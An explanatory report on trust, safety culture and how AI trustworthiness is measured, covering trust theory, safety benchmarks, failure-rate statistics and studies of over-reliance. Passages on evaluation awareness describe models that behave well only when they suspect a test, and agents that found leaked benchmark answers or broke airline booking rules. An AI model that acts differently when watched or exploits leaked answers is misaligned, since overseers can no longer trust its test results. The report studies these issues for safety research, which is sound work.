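# Trust, safety culture and the pace of safety research as AI use spreads

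## What trust, trustworthiness and safety culture mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that answer questions, write text and software, and carry out tasks on a computer came into general use after November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. The people who use these systems can rarely see how they produce an answer, and often cannot tell whether the answer is good. Two older fields of study can help explain what would make it safe to rely on them. Researchers in psychology and management have long studied trust, including why people are willing to depend on others they cannot supervise. Engineers and regulators in hazardous industries, especially nuclear power, have studied safety culture, the shared values and habits that determine how much attention safety gets when it competes with other aims.

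### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system, an organisation or another person when they stand to lose something if it fails. Trustworthiness is a property of whatever they rely on. A trustworthy system does what people rely on it to do, even when nobody checks. People confuse the two in everyday speech, so "a lack of trust in AI" may describe the public's attitude or the software itself.

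Suppose a driver needs her brakes repaired and can choose between two mechanics. The first is friendly, explains everything and has plenty of customers, but he doesn't deserve their trust because he skips the brake test on busy afternoons. The second tests every brake twice, but he is curt, his office is untidy, and most drivers go elsewhere. A campaign to make drivers more trusting would mostly send more of them to the first mechanic. The driver needs calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how trustworthy the mechanic is for the job at hand.

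Much later work on trust builds on *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, by the management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995). The paper defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, based on the expectation that the other party will do something important to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control them. The last condition is important because someone who can watch everything another party does and punish every lapse has little need to trust them.

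It also lets Mayer and colleagues separate trust from cooperation, predictability and confidence, which people mistake for it. An employee may cooperate with a colleague he distrusts because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for harming him. A boss who always "shoots the messenger" is predictable, and for that reason nobody brings him bad news. The distinction between trust and confidence comes from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann. People who leave home every morning without a weapon have usually not considered the alternative, so they are confident rather than trusting. The same distinctions apply to software. A chatbot that gets one kind of question wrong every time is predictable, but that gives users no reason to trust its answers to those questions. A user who copies out its answer without considering that it could be wrong is confident in Luhmann's sense. He has not decided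 to trust the chatbot, and he has not weighed any evidence about its faults.

### Ability, goodwill and integrity

Earlier writers had named anything from one to ten qualities that lead people to trust someone. Mayer and colleagues reduce them to three.

Ability is skill within a particular domain. For example, colleagues may trust an employee with technical analysis but not with contacting an important customer. Goodwill, or benevolence, is the extent to which the truster believes that the other wants to do them good, apart from any profit in it. Integrity is the truster's perception that the other keeps to a set of principles and that those principles are acceptable. A party that openly and consistently pursues profit at all costs keeps to a principle, but only somebody who accepts that principle would credit the party with integrity. People judge integrity from past consistency, reports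 from third parties, and whether actions match words.

A person can have some of the three qualities, ability, goodwill and integrity, and lack others, as Mayer and colleagues show with a junior employee choosing a mentor. An honest mentor who knows little about the company cannot help much. An honest and very able mentor with no attachment to the junior may hear her admit a mistake and use it in whatever way serves the company. A mentor who means well but lacks ability may tell the wrong people and damage her career. A shortfall in any of the three can therefore undermine trust, though each is a matter of degree and the paper does not specify how low one can fall before trust fails. Mayer and colleagues also propose that integrity matters most early in a relationship, when the truster has little to go on besides other people's reports, and that goodwill matters more as the two parties deal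 with each other. People also differ in how readily they trust anyone, so the same evidence can leave one person trusting and another wary.

This account describes all three qualities as the truster perceives them. It explains why the driver picks the friendly mechanic, but it doesn't cover the state of her brakes. Establishing actual trustworthiness requires evidence independent of the truster's impressions. The gap between perceived and actual trustworthiness may be unusually wide with AI. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024), a proposal for regulating high-risk AI, warns that an advanced system may look trustworthy and helpful whether or not it is.

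### The machine and its maker

Mayer and colleagues wrote about one person's trust in another at work, and they limited their definition to parties whom the truster perceives to act "with volition". This excludes a bridge but can include a chatbot, because the condition depends on the truster's perception. A user who feels that a chatbot is trying to help her can trust it under the 1995 definition, even if she is wrong about what goes on inside it. Whether a machine can have the qualities for which people trust it is a separate question, and the answer depends on the quality.

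The concept of ability applies easily to AI systems. Testers can measure how often a system translates contracts correctly, but a good score on contracts doesn't justify relying on it for drug doses.

The idea of goodwill does not carry over well to AI. Crediting a machine with goodwill means supposing that it wants something for the user. A helpful answer is weak evidence of that, since a system could produce the same answer without wanting anything. The people who build the system can have goodwill or lack it, for instance when they choose whether to tune a product for the user's benefit or to increase the time users spend on it. But a mentor's personal attachment has no real counterpart between a company and its millions of customers, and a company selling subscriptions always has the profit motive that Mayer and colleagues set aside. Users can still reasonably ask how the company behaves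 when its interests conflict with theirs.

Integrity applies partly to the developer and partly to the AI system. The developer chooses principles and answers for them, publishing commitments that it then keeps or breaks. The system's equivalent of keeping to principles is acting the same way whether or not it is watched. Wasil and colleagues describe two hypothetical models that produce identical outputs in some set of circumstances. One has learned to follow its developer's instructions, while the other has learned, without anyone intending it, to follow them under monitoring and disregard them when it infers that the evaluator is inattentive. Nobody could tell the two apart from those outputs alone. Wasil and colleagues suggest that developers should have to show that they can distinguish such models by examining their internal workings, though in 2024 they knew of no case in which the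 most common method for such examination had meaningfully strengthened an argument for safety.

Trust can apply to an AI model as well as to the company behind it. Developers do not write a model's behaviour line by line; it emerges from training, so a company full of honest and well-meaning people could still produce the second of those two models. Good evidence about the company therefore does not settle whether its model can be trusted. Some might say that people merely rely on machines and trust only the companies behind them. This view usefully keeps responsibility with those who can answer for it, but it suits ordinary tools better than AI.

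### Safety culture

A company's goodwill and integrity have to show in what its staff do on an ordinary working day, and safety culture is the closest thing to a studied account of that. In April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for nuclear energy, held a meeting to review the accident, and the agency's advisory group of safety experts introduced the term "safety culture" in its report on that meeting the same year.

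The term "safety culture" spread before anyone had clearly defined it. The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) defined it as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensure that "as an overriding priority" nuclear plant safety issues receive "the attention warranted by their ...". In practice, this meant putting safety ahead of production targets and project schedules where necessary. The report added that good procedures are not enough if staff follow them mechanically, and that although attitudes cannot be observed directly, they have visible effects that an assessor can examine. Managers were expected to respond, "But this is what we do already", so the report included a long series of questions that an organisation could use to examine itself.

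Later history gives some reason for caution about the idea of safety culture. According to *Three Decades after Chernobyl*, a study of the accident's causes, two reports written in 1991 contradicted the original account of the operators' errors and gave an entirely new picture of the organisation that designed the reactor. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) revised the agency's conclusions accordingly but kept the diagnosis of poor safety culture and broadened it. In a passage that *Much ado about safety culture* (2006) reprints, it said the accident "flowed from deficient safety culture" at the plant and throughout the Soviet organisations that designed, operated and regulated nuclear power. The diagnosis may have survived the change in the evidence because it was right at a deeper level, or because the term is loose enough to fit almost any accident. The second explanation has some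 support. RSSB's *What is safety culture?*, a guide from the British rail industry's safety body, lists definitions as loose as "the way we do things around here" and acknowledges that none is universal.

Researchers usually measure safety culture through safety climate, which is what staff say in surveys about how their workplace treats safety. The surveys provide data that researchers can count, though this only partly solves the problem of measuring culture.

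The definition is easy to apply beyond nuclear plants. By 2016 the IAEA had replaced "nuclear plant safety" with the broader "protection and safety", according to the glossary entry in ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019). Wasil and colleagues apply the idea to AI, listing a developer's safety culture, information security and capacity to respond to emergencies among the evidence that a regulator could ask for.

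### How widely people use AI

At a press briefing on 2 December 2026, OpenAI said ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). The weekly figure had passed one billion only in August, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. These are the company's own counts. An OpenAI product lead said that users who once came mostly for help with writing and code now also ask about money and health. OpenAI has begun to sell agents, called dots, that act without a prompt. They can sign in to the user's accounts with permission and pay for purchases, though the user confirms each payment. Mediasat reports that dots now come with the $20-a-month plan.

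AI use by businesses is harder to measure. Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau sends a survey to 200,000 firms asking whether they used AI in any business function during the previous two weeks, as the programmer Simon Willison explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026). The share answering yes rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's compilation of the Bureau's data. Then a presidential order renamed the technology "Super Intelligence" in federal documents, and the Bureau changed its question to match. The share answering yes was 24.2% and 25.0% in the next two rounds. "Do not know" answers rose from 9.6% to 13.9% in the first round after the change, according to International Business Times UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They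 Use AI*, although nobody has shown that the new name caused the increase.

Some surveys put the share of firms using AI well above a quarter. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of firms used AI. The estimates differ partly because of which firms researchers count and how they count them. Most firms are small, and larger ones use AI more. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of American firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, but weighting firms by their number of employees raised the figure to 32%. "Use" can also mean very little. The executives in the four-country survey used AI for an average of an hour and a half a week. None of these figures measures trust, and the Economics Observatory notes that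 in most countries where pollsters have asked, more people feel concerned than excited about AI.

### The argument from dependence

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Deployment means putting a model to use, either with the public or inside the company that made it. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Safety research aims to make AI systems less likely to cause harm, and counts of it vary with how broadly it is defined. Capability research aims to make AI systems able to do more. Some work is both, since a technique that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully also makes it a better product.

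A driver with bad brakes can get a second opinion from another mechanic, but a person who asks a chatbot about a drug dose cannot inspect the model, and if she could judge the answer she would not have needed to ask. When a billion people are in her position, others have to do almost all the checking. Her safety depends on whether the maker puts safety first even when that takes extra money or time, and on whether safety research finds a model's faults before they cause harm. If either fails, her trust is misplaced, even if the system has worked well for her so far.

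One objection is that users do check a good deal, since a program runs or crashes and a recipe works or doesn't. But that helps little where mistakes surface late or never, as with a wrong dose or a subtly bad contract. Another is that law and outside inspection might produce good conduct without anybody having to trust the maker's character, much as a manager can keep an employee's hostile colleague in line. Wasil and colleagues want something of this kind. They would place the burden of proof on the developer, which would have to show a regulator that its risks fall below a set threshold, much as the designer of a nuclear reactor must show that it expects core damage less than once in 10,000 years. But much of the evidence would still come from the company's own staff, who decide what to test and what to write down, so the company's habits would still matter.

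The phrase "before the harm is done" is also debatable. Software companies routinely release faulty products and fix the faults as users complain, which may be good enough for most of what a chatbot does. This approach works where early failures are small, visible and reversible, so the argument from dependence is strongest where a failure would be large, hidden and irreversible.

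## How the trustworthiness of an AI system is measured

Trustworthiness is too broad to measure with a single test. For example, a system can give accurate answers but leak its users' private information. Standards bodies therefore divide trustworthiness into narrower properties, and researchers write tests for the ones they know how to measure.

### Two official lists

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes an AI Risk Management Framework for organisations that build or use AI. Its chapter on trust, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system: validity and reliability; safety; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; explainability and interpretability; privacy protection; and fairness, which includes managing harmful bias. Validity means that the system meets the requirements of its intended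 use. Reliability means that it performs as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions. NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the other characteristics. It is now revising the framework.

The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI set out its own seven requirements in 2019: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability. The two lists mostly overlap, but the European one makes human oversight a separate requirement, so a system that works well can still fall short if nobody can overrule it.

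Accuracy is the easiest of these properties to test, since testers can ask questions with known answers and count the mistakes. Security is harder to test. A company can hire people to attack its system, but if they fail, other attackers might still succeed. Accountability depends mostly on the company's procedures and the law, so testing the software won't show who would be held responsible for a mistake.

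There are many tests of fairness but no agreement on which is right. Suppose a bank uses AI to screen loan applications from two groups whose repayment records differ. The bank can approve the same share of each group, or it can hold every applicant to the same predicted chance of repayment, but it generally can't do both. NIST acknowledges that ideas of fairness differ between cultures and between uses of AI. Explainability is also hard to measure. A chatbot will readily explain its answer, but researchers have no agreed way to check that the explanation matches the computation that produced the answer.

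The properties also conflict. A hospital with few patients who have a rare disease may make their records less precise to protect their privacy, which makes its model less accurate for them and arguably less fair to them. NIST describes this kind of trade-off, as well as trade-offs between accuracy and interpretability and between interpretability and privacy. It doesn't specify how much of one property to give up for another, and it leaves the choice of measures and thresholds to human judgement. It also warns that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", which is a good reason to distrust any single score that averages the properties.

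### What safety benchmarks score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Two well-known safety benchmarks are TrustLLM and Stanford University's HELM Safety, and ratings of AI companies such as the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) use both. HELM Safety combines five older test sets. Most of them check how a model responds to harmful requests, but one, XSTest, includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. Without such questions, a model could get a perfect safety score by refusing everything.

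A model's measured refusal rate depends on how its replies are scored. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) used three tests of refusal and had a language model grade the replies. On SorryBench, a reply that partly fulfils a harmful request counts as compliance, even if it includes disclaimers. On AgentHarm, where the model acts as an agent and carries out a task in several steps, a single refusal makes the whole run count as a refusal. An agent that completed three steps of a fraud and declined the fourth could therefore count as having refused. A high refusal rate shows that a model turns down requests similar in kind and wording to those in the test, but it is no evidence that the model gives the right drug dose to someone who asks in good faith.

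A newer set of measures covers the harm an agent does while carrying out legitimate work. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two existing benchmarks. GAIA sets tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning, and the Princeton team used 165 of them. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent issues refunds and changes bookings. The team used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

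On τ-bench, a language model reads the record of each run and looks for broken rules, such as changing a booking without authorisation, charging the wrong amount or skipping an identity check. It rates each violation as low, medium or high in severity, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The safety score is then

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations).

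Safety scores on Princeton's public dashboard, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, combine how often an agent breaks a rule with how severe the violations are. An agent that commits a severe violation on 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a minor violation on 4%. Scores on the dashboard run from 0.77 to 1.00. The agent ranked second overall scored 0.97, although it broke a rule on about 6% of tasks, with an average severity slightly above medium. The agent that scored 1.00 broke a rule on about 1% of tasks, and its score was rounded up. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging can hide a rare catastrophe.

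High scores can also come from leaked answers. When the Princeton team audited its own GAIA set-up, it found that the agents had access to a file containing the correct answers. File paths also revealed the benchmark's name, and in many cases an agent went straight to a website that hosted the answers. The team closed all three routes before publishing its final results.

### Whether an agent does the same thing twice

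Benchmarks usually report one run of each task. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times under identical conditions, with deliberate randomness set to zero in models that allowed it. They scored each task's consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded, and averaged the scores across tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and would score 0 if the runs split evenly. If an airline's agent approves the same refund three times and denies it twice, p is 0.6 and the score is 0.04.

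Average scores for the 15 agents ranged from 0.55 to 0.87. These figures replace those in an early version of the paper, which used a formula that gave a task zero if even one run differed from the others. The main finding is unchanged. Accuracy rose considerably over 24 months of releases, while overall reliability improved only slightly. Overall reliability also covers how well agents handle faults and rewording, and whether their stated confidence matches their results. Agents mostly coped when the team made tools fail at random, but many did worse when it reworded the instructions without changing their meaning.

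Consistency alone is of little value. The least accurate agent on the dashboard succeeded on 16.7% of tasks but scored 0.80 for consistency because it failed so consistently. Predictable failures at least let users know what to avoid, as with the chatbot that always gets one kind of question wrong. Inconsistency does more damage when an agent works unsupervised. An agent that succeeds nine times out of ten and fails at random has only a 59% chance of completing five runs without a failure.

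Inconsistency may persist even as models improve. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They accept that a model that never fails would be perfectly consistent, but say that current models are far from that point. Their evidence covers two benchmarks, with one software set-up for each, so results could differ for other kinds of work.

### How many clean trials it takes

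The failures that matter most may be too rare to appear in a few hundred test runs. If no failures appear, we can conclude only that the failure rate is probably below a certain level, not that it is zero.

Suppose a system fails on a fixed share p of uses, and testers run n independent trials. Each trial goes well with probability 1 − p, so all n go well with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who have seen no failure want to know how high p could still be. At the usual 95% level of confidence, they can rule out any p so high that a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. The borderline value satisfies

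(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If an AI system completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 100 trials, the rule gives a bound of 3%, and the exact figure is 2.95%. The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but the trials can't show that.

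To show a failure rate below one in a million, testers therefore need about three million trials without a failure. Even if each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users used it only once a week, a failure rate of one in a million would mean about 1,200 failures a week. The table applies the same arithmetic to other numbers of trials. Its first two rows are for the Princeton tests, which had 26 and 165 tasks run five times each, on the generous assumption that every run was independent and had no failures.

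| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per week the bound allows, at 1.2 billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 2.3% | 28 million |
| 825 | 0.36% | 4.4 million |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,200 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | about 1 |

A single failure during testing raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the testers would need 4.7 million trials to make the same claim. Grading three million answers at a minute each would take one person about 25 working years, so testers use another language model to grade them. If that model misses half of the failures, they need twice as many trials.

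The same arithmetic applies in other industries. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. To demonstrate that through flight hours alone, a single aircraft would have to fly for about 340,000 years without such an error. Engineers in hazardous industries also analyse a system's design, and American nuclear regulators model thousands of ways a reactor could fail. This is much harder for a language model, because its behaviour emerges from training and engineers have no list of parts to work from.

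### Why real use breaks the assumptions

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, but neither assumption fits a chatbot well.

A model's failure rate can change even when the model doesn't, because people's questions change. Suppose one kind of question about a new drug makes up one in 10,000 uses, and the model gets it wrong one time in a hundred. If it makes no other mistakes, its overall failure rate is one in a million. If a news story then makes the question a hundred times more common, the failure rate rises to one in 10,000. NIST sensibly asks testers to use test sets that represent the conditions of expected use, but a general-purpose chatbot has no settled conditions of use.

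Some users also look for failures deliberately. An ordinary user is unlikely to encounter a fault that occurs once in a million requests, but someone running a program that sends a million variations of a request is much more likely to find it. That person can then post the successful wording online, and the failure rate may be close to 100% for everyone who copies it.

Failures are also not independent. Pharmacists make different mistakes on different days, and a colleague can often catch them, but copies of one model tend to make the same mistake on the same question, wherever people ask it. The 1,200 weekly failures in the example might therefore come unevenly, with almost none for months and then a great many in one afternoon, after an update or a change in what people ask. The same problem reduces the value of repeated tests. If an agent always behaves identically on a given task, five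 runs of 26 tasks provide only 26 independent pieces of evidence, and the upper bound on the failure rate after a clean record is about 11% instead of 2.3%.

Three million trials without a failure would rule out many bad systems. But the result applies only to the kind of input tested, and extending it to real use requires a separate argument that real inputs are similar. Even then, a test of only one component would not establish whether the whole system is safe.

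### Models that recognise a test

A test is also less like real use if the model can tell the two apart, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 records of AI conversations and tasks, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. They asked each of 12 models up to five questions about every record, such as whether the exchange seemed to serve a real need or to measure performance.

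The result is reported as AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones. The scores are somewhat biased, partly because some models' writing looks more like real use than others'. They also measure only what models can do when asked, not whether a model raises the question unprompted or acts differently because of the answer.

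Models sometimes remark, unprompted, that a request looks like a test. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the remark may appear there. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made such remarks in 10 to 15% of behavioural audits, against 1 to 3% for earlier models, according to the essay *where we are on evaluation awareness*. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model voiced suspicion of being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

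A model may detect that it is being tested without showing this in its output. Heidari and colleagues examined six models whose internal workings researchers can inspect. In each, they found an internal signal that separated test prompts from ordinary ones, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer of the network. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's outputs contained no sign of awareness, and the internal signal poorly predicted which outputs did. Counting outputs that express suspicion of a test will therefore miss many cases in which the model detected one.

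It is harder to establish whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Anthropic tried to suppress this recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by turning down internal features associated with fake or suspicious content. According to the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, the model then voiced suspicion much less often and misbehaved more. The obvious explanation is that it had behaved better because it recognised the test.

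Feng and colleagues give a reason to be careful with that reading. They found the 5,000 neurons, the small units that make up the network, whose activity differed most between sentences in which a model remarked on being tested and the rest of its reasoning. They held each of these neurons at its ordinary average. Across the models and tests in their main experiments, such remarks had appeared in 12.6% to 51.8% of runs, and afterwards appeared in at most 1.4%. In QwQ-32B, the model they studied most closely, refusals of harmful requests also fell. But refusals fell even in runs where the model had made no such remark, and the loss of the remarks accounted for only 4 to 10% of the drop. About half of the drop came from changing a part of the same neurons' output that pushes the model towards refusing. Suppressing awareness of being tested had therefore also damaged part of what makes the model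 refuse, and Anthropic's experiment may have done the same.

Other experimenters have added remarks about testing to a model's reasoning, or removed them, and have mostly seen small changes in its answers. This fits the Tokyo result. Recognizing a test may still affect a model's answers through processes that don't appear in its written reasoning, which are much harder to isolate.

If a model suspects that it is being tested, a refusal test could make it look safer or more dangerous than it is, depending on what it takes the test to be for. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* reports that models may comply more readily with harmful prompts if real consequences seem absent. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) studied 55 prompts on which Qwen3-32B often suspected a test, and found that the model was more likely to comply when its reasoning treated the prompt as a test of its capabilities.

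All the scores in this section depend on how much models change their behaviour when they recognise a test, and nobody has a reliable figure for that. The refusal rates are the most likely to be distorted, since their prompts are often easy to spot as tests. An airline agent's safety score could also be too high if the agent checks identities more carefully when the customer seems fake. Running more trials doesn't solve the problem. Three million trials without a failure put an upper bound on how often a model fails when it may have recognised a test. Another three million would tighten that bound, but they wouldn't show how often the model fails when it doesn't suspect a test.

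The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, offers a partial defence of test results when a model suspects it is being tested. If the task itself prompts the suspicion, the same task should prompt it in real use as well. A genuine request for help with a poisoning may look as much like a test as the benchmark's version does, in which case the benchmark's result still holds. The problem is clues that exist only in the test environment, such as a fake company with three employees and an empty inbox.

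Researchers are trying to remove those clues. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* describes a method that rewords test prompts to look more like real use while keeping their meaning. Another approach replays real conversations and has the model under test write a new final reply. Li and colleagues found that these replays still carry the original model's style, even after they replaced the last nine messages. They recommend using conversations from the same model family, but a developer testing a new model before release has no real conversations with that model to replay.

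## How people come to trust an AI system, and when that trust is misplaced

Few people who use a chatbot have seen its test scores, and those who have must still judge whether the scores apply to their own questions. Most people decide how much to rely on an AI system from other evidence, such as how an answer reads and whether earlier answers turned out well. This evidence ranges from good indicators of reliability to nearly useless ones.

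### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Researchers first studied the problem in autopilots, alarms and factory controls. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) described two opposite failures. Misuse is relying on automation so heavily that people stop monitoring it or let it bias their decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped, often because of false alarms. The usual terms are now over-reliance and under-reliance.

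*Trust in automation* (2004), a research review by Lee and See, traces both over-reliance and under-reliance on automation to poorly calibrated trust. People may rely on automation too much when they trust it beyond its capabilities, and too little when they trust it less than its capabilities warrant. In one of the review's examples, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In another, operators at some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

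Some researchers treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, because other factors affect whether trust leads to reliance. An operator who trusts a system may still not use it, either because they have no time to switch it on or because they are more confident in their own skill.

Trust that matches a system's average reliability can still be too high or too low for most tasks. Suppose a chatbot is almost always right about grammar and often wrong about drug doses. A user who trusts it moderately for everything will waste time checking its grammar and accept too many of its doses without checking. Lee and See therefore also ask how specific trust is, meaning how closely it matches the system's ability at a particular function and moment.

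### When trust is warranted

Trust can match reliability by luck. Suppose a driver picks a mechanic to repair her brakes because his office is tidy, and he happens to test every brake. Her trust matches his reliability, but if he started skipping the tests, she would keep going back.

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) calls trust in an AI model warranted only if the model's trustworthiness causes it. If changing the model's real ability would change the user's trust, the trust is warranted. The paper's example of unwarranted trust is trust based on a polished interface. A company with a large budget can afford both a good model and a polished interface, so the two often go together. But a user who trusts the model because of its interface will keep trusting it even if the next version is worse.

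Jacovi and colleagues also want people to state what they are trusting a model to do, which they call a contract. Trusting a model to be correct and trusting it not to discriminate by race are different contracts and need different evidence. Evidence can come from the model's reasoning or from its results. Reasoning warrants trust if the user understands how the model actually reached its answer and the method matches her idea of sound reasoning. A layperson reading about a drug interaction usually doesn't know what sound reasoning about it would look like. Results warrant trust if the cases somebody checked resemble the ones the user will bring.

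### How trust forms

Lee and See report that people who start with unreliable automation trust it less even after it improves, while trust that starts high holds up better if the automation later becomes less reliable. People also don't use a system they distrust, so they never see that it has improved. When they trust a system highly, they monitor it less and miss some of its faults.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell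 from 82.3% to 45.5%. No group started with wrong suggestions, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a good first impression from a general readiness to follow AI suggestions.

Experience of a system's successes and errors is the best guide to its reliability, provided that people find out which answers were wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how much that condition matters. American undergraduates answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and got about half of them right. Each student then discussed five of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which was instructed to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as it could. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group.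 In the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer, on a question the student had felt unsure about.

In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after every conversation. In the fifth conversation, 95% of those whose adviser had always been right switched to its answer, compared with 61% of those whose adviser had always been wrong. (The students were so unsure that about 40% would have switched by chance.) The second experiment, with 128 students, was the same except that nobody told them the correct answers. The figures were then 90% and 89%, so four wrong answers in a row made no measurable difference to how often students switched.

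In a third experiment, the fifth question was now one that the student had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Among students who talked with the adviser and had no feedback, 38% gave up their correct answer if the adviser had been right before and 48% if it had been wrong, a difference that could be due to chance. With feedback, the figures were 67% and 21%.

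The 67% figure suggests that feedback does not solve the problem. These students had correctly learned from experience that the adviser was reliable, and two-thirds of them then followed it against something they knew. Feedback had calibrated their trust to the adviser's record, but could not show them that the fifth answer was the exception.

People can detect some bad advice without feedback, but mostly on subjects where they need advice least. In the first conversation, before the adviser had a record, students who felt sure about the question were persuaded 84% of the time when it argued for the truth and 57% when it argued for a falsehood. When they felt unsure, the adviser was no more persuasive arguing for the truth than for a falsehood.

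Fluency and a confident tone are much weaker evidence that an answer is correct. In the third experiment, Jones and colleagues gave some students a one-line message claiming that a particular answer was correct, instead of a conversation. On the fifth question, the message persuaded 17% of students and a conversation persuaded 42%. The adviser was wrong every time, so the extra persuasion had nothing to do with accuracy. But the conversations contained arguments as well as fluent prose, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tone. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent, assured language makes clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice, but found no study that tested this directly.

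Older research found the same weakness in how people judged websites. According to Lee and See, sites seemed more credible to people if they responded quickly, listed a physical address or showed photographs of the organisation. Lee and See note that such features have no obvious link to what a system can do.

The maker's reputation is sometimes a good reason to trust an AI system. People trust engineers they have never met because they know that engineers are trained and regulated, and that is reasonable where the training and regulation are good. Trusting a company's reputation can also be reasonable if it comes from the company's record on the same kind of task. Expert endorsement is harder to use because the user has to judge whether the expert deserves trust.

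### Asking people and watching them

The simplest way to measure trust is to give people a questionnaire, often with a seven-point scale, about how reliable a system seems or how likely they would be to follow its advice. Jacovi and colleagues object that many such studies don't measure trust, because the task is trivial and the participants have nothing to lose.

The alternative is to watch what people do. In the usual method, which psychologists developed for advice between people, a participant answers a question, receives advice and then gives a final answer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) says that appropriate reliance has two parts, relying on the AI when its advice is good and on oneself when it isn't. Two rates capture the corresponding failures:

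over-reliance rate = wrong advice accepted ÷ all wrong advice given

under-reliance rate = right advice rejected ÷ all right advice given

Suppose two groups each make 100 decisions between two options, with advice from an AI that is right 80 times and wrong 20 times. Afterwards, both groups rate their trust in it at an average of 5 out of 7.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Trust rating | 5 | 5 |
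| Right advice accepted, out of 80 | 76 | 64 |
| Wrong advice accepted, out of 20 | 16 | 4 |
| Over-reliance rate | 80% | 20% |
| Under-reliance rate | 5% | 20% |
| Correct final decisions | 80% | 80% |

The groups report equal trust and do equally well, but they rely on the adviser differently. Group A accepts nearly all of its advice, while Group B catches most of the errors but also rejects some good advice. This difference matters when the adviser's accuracy changes. If an update left the adviser right only half the time and neither group changed its habits, Group A would make 57.5% of its decisions correctly and Group B would still make 80% correctly. If the adviser became perfect, Group A would score 95% and Group B would stay at 80%.

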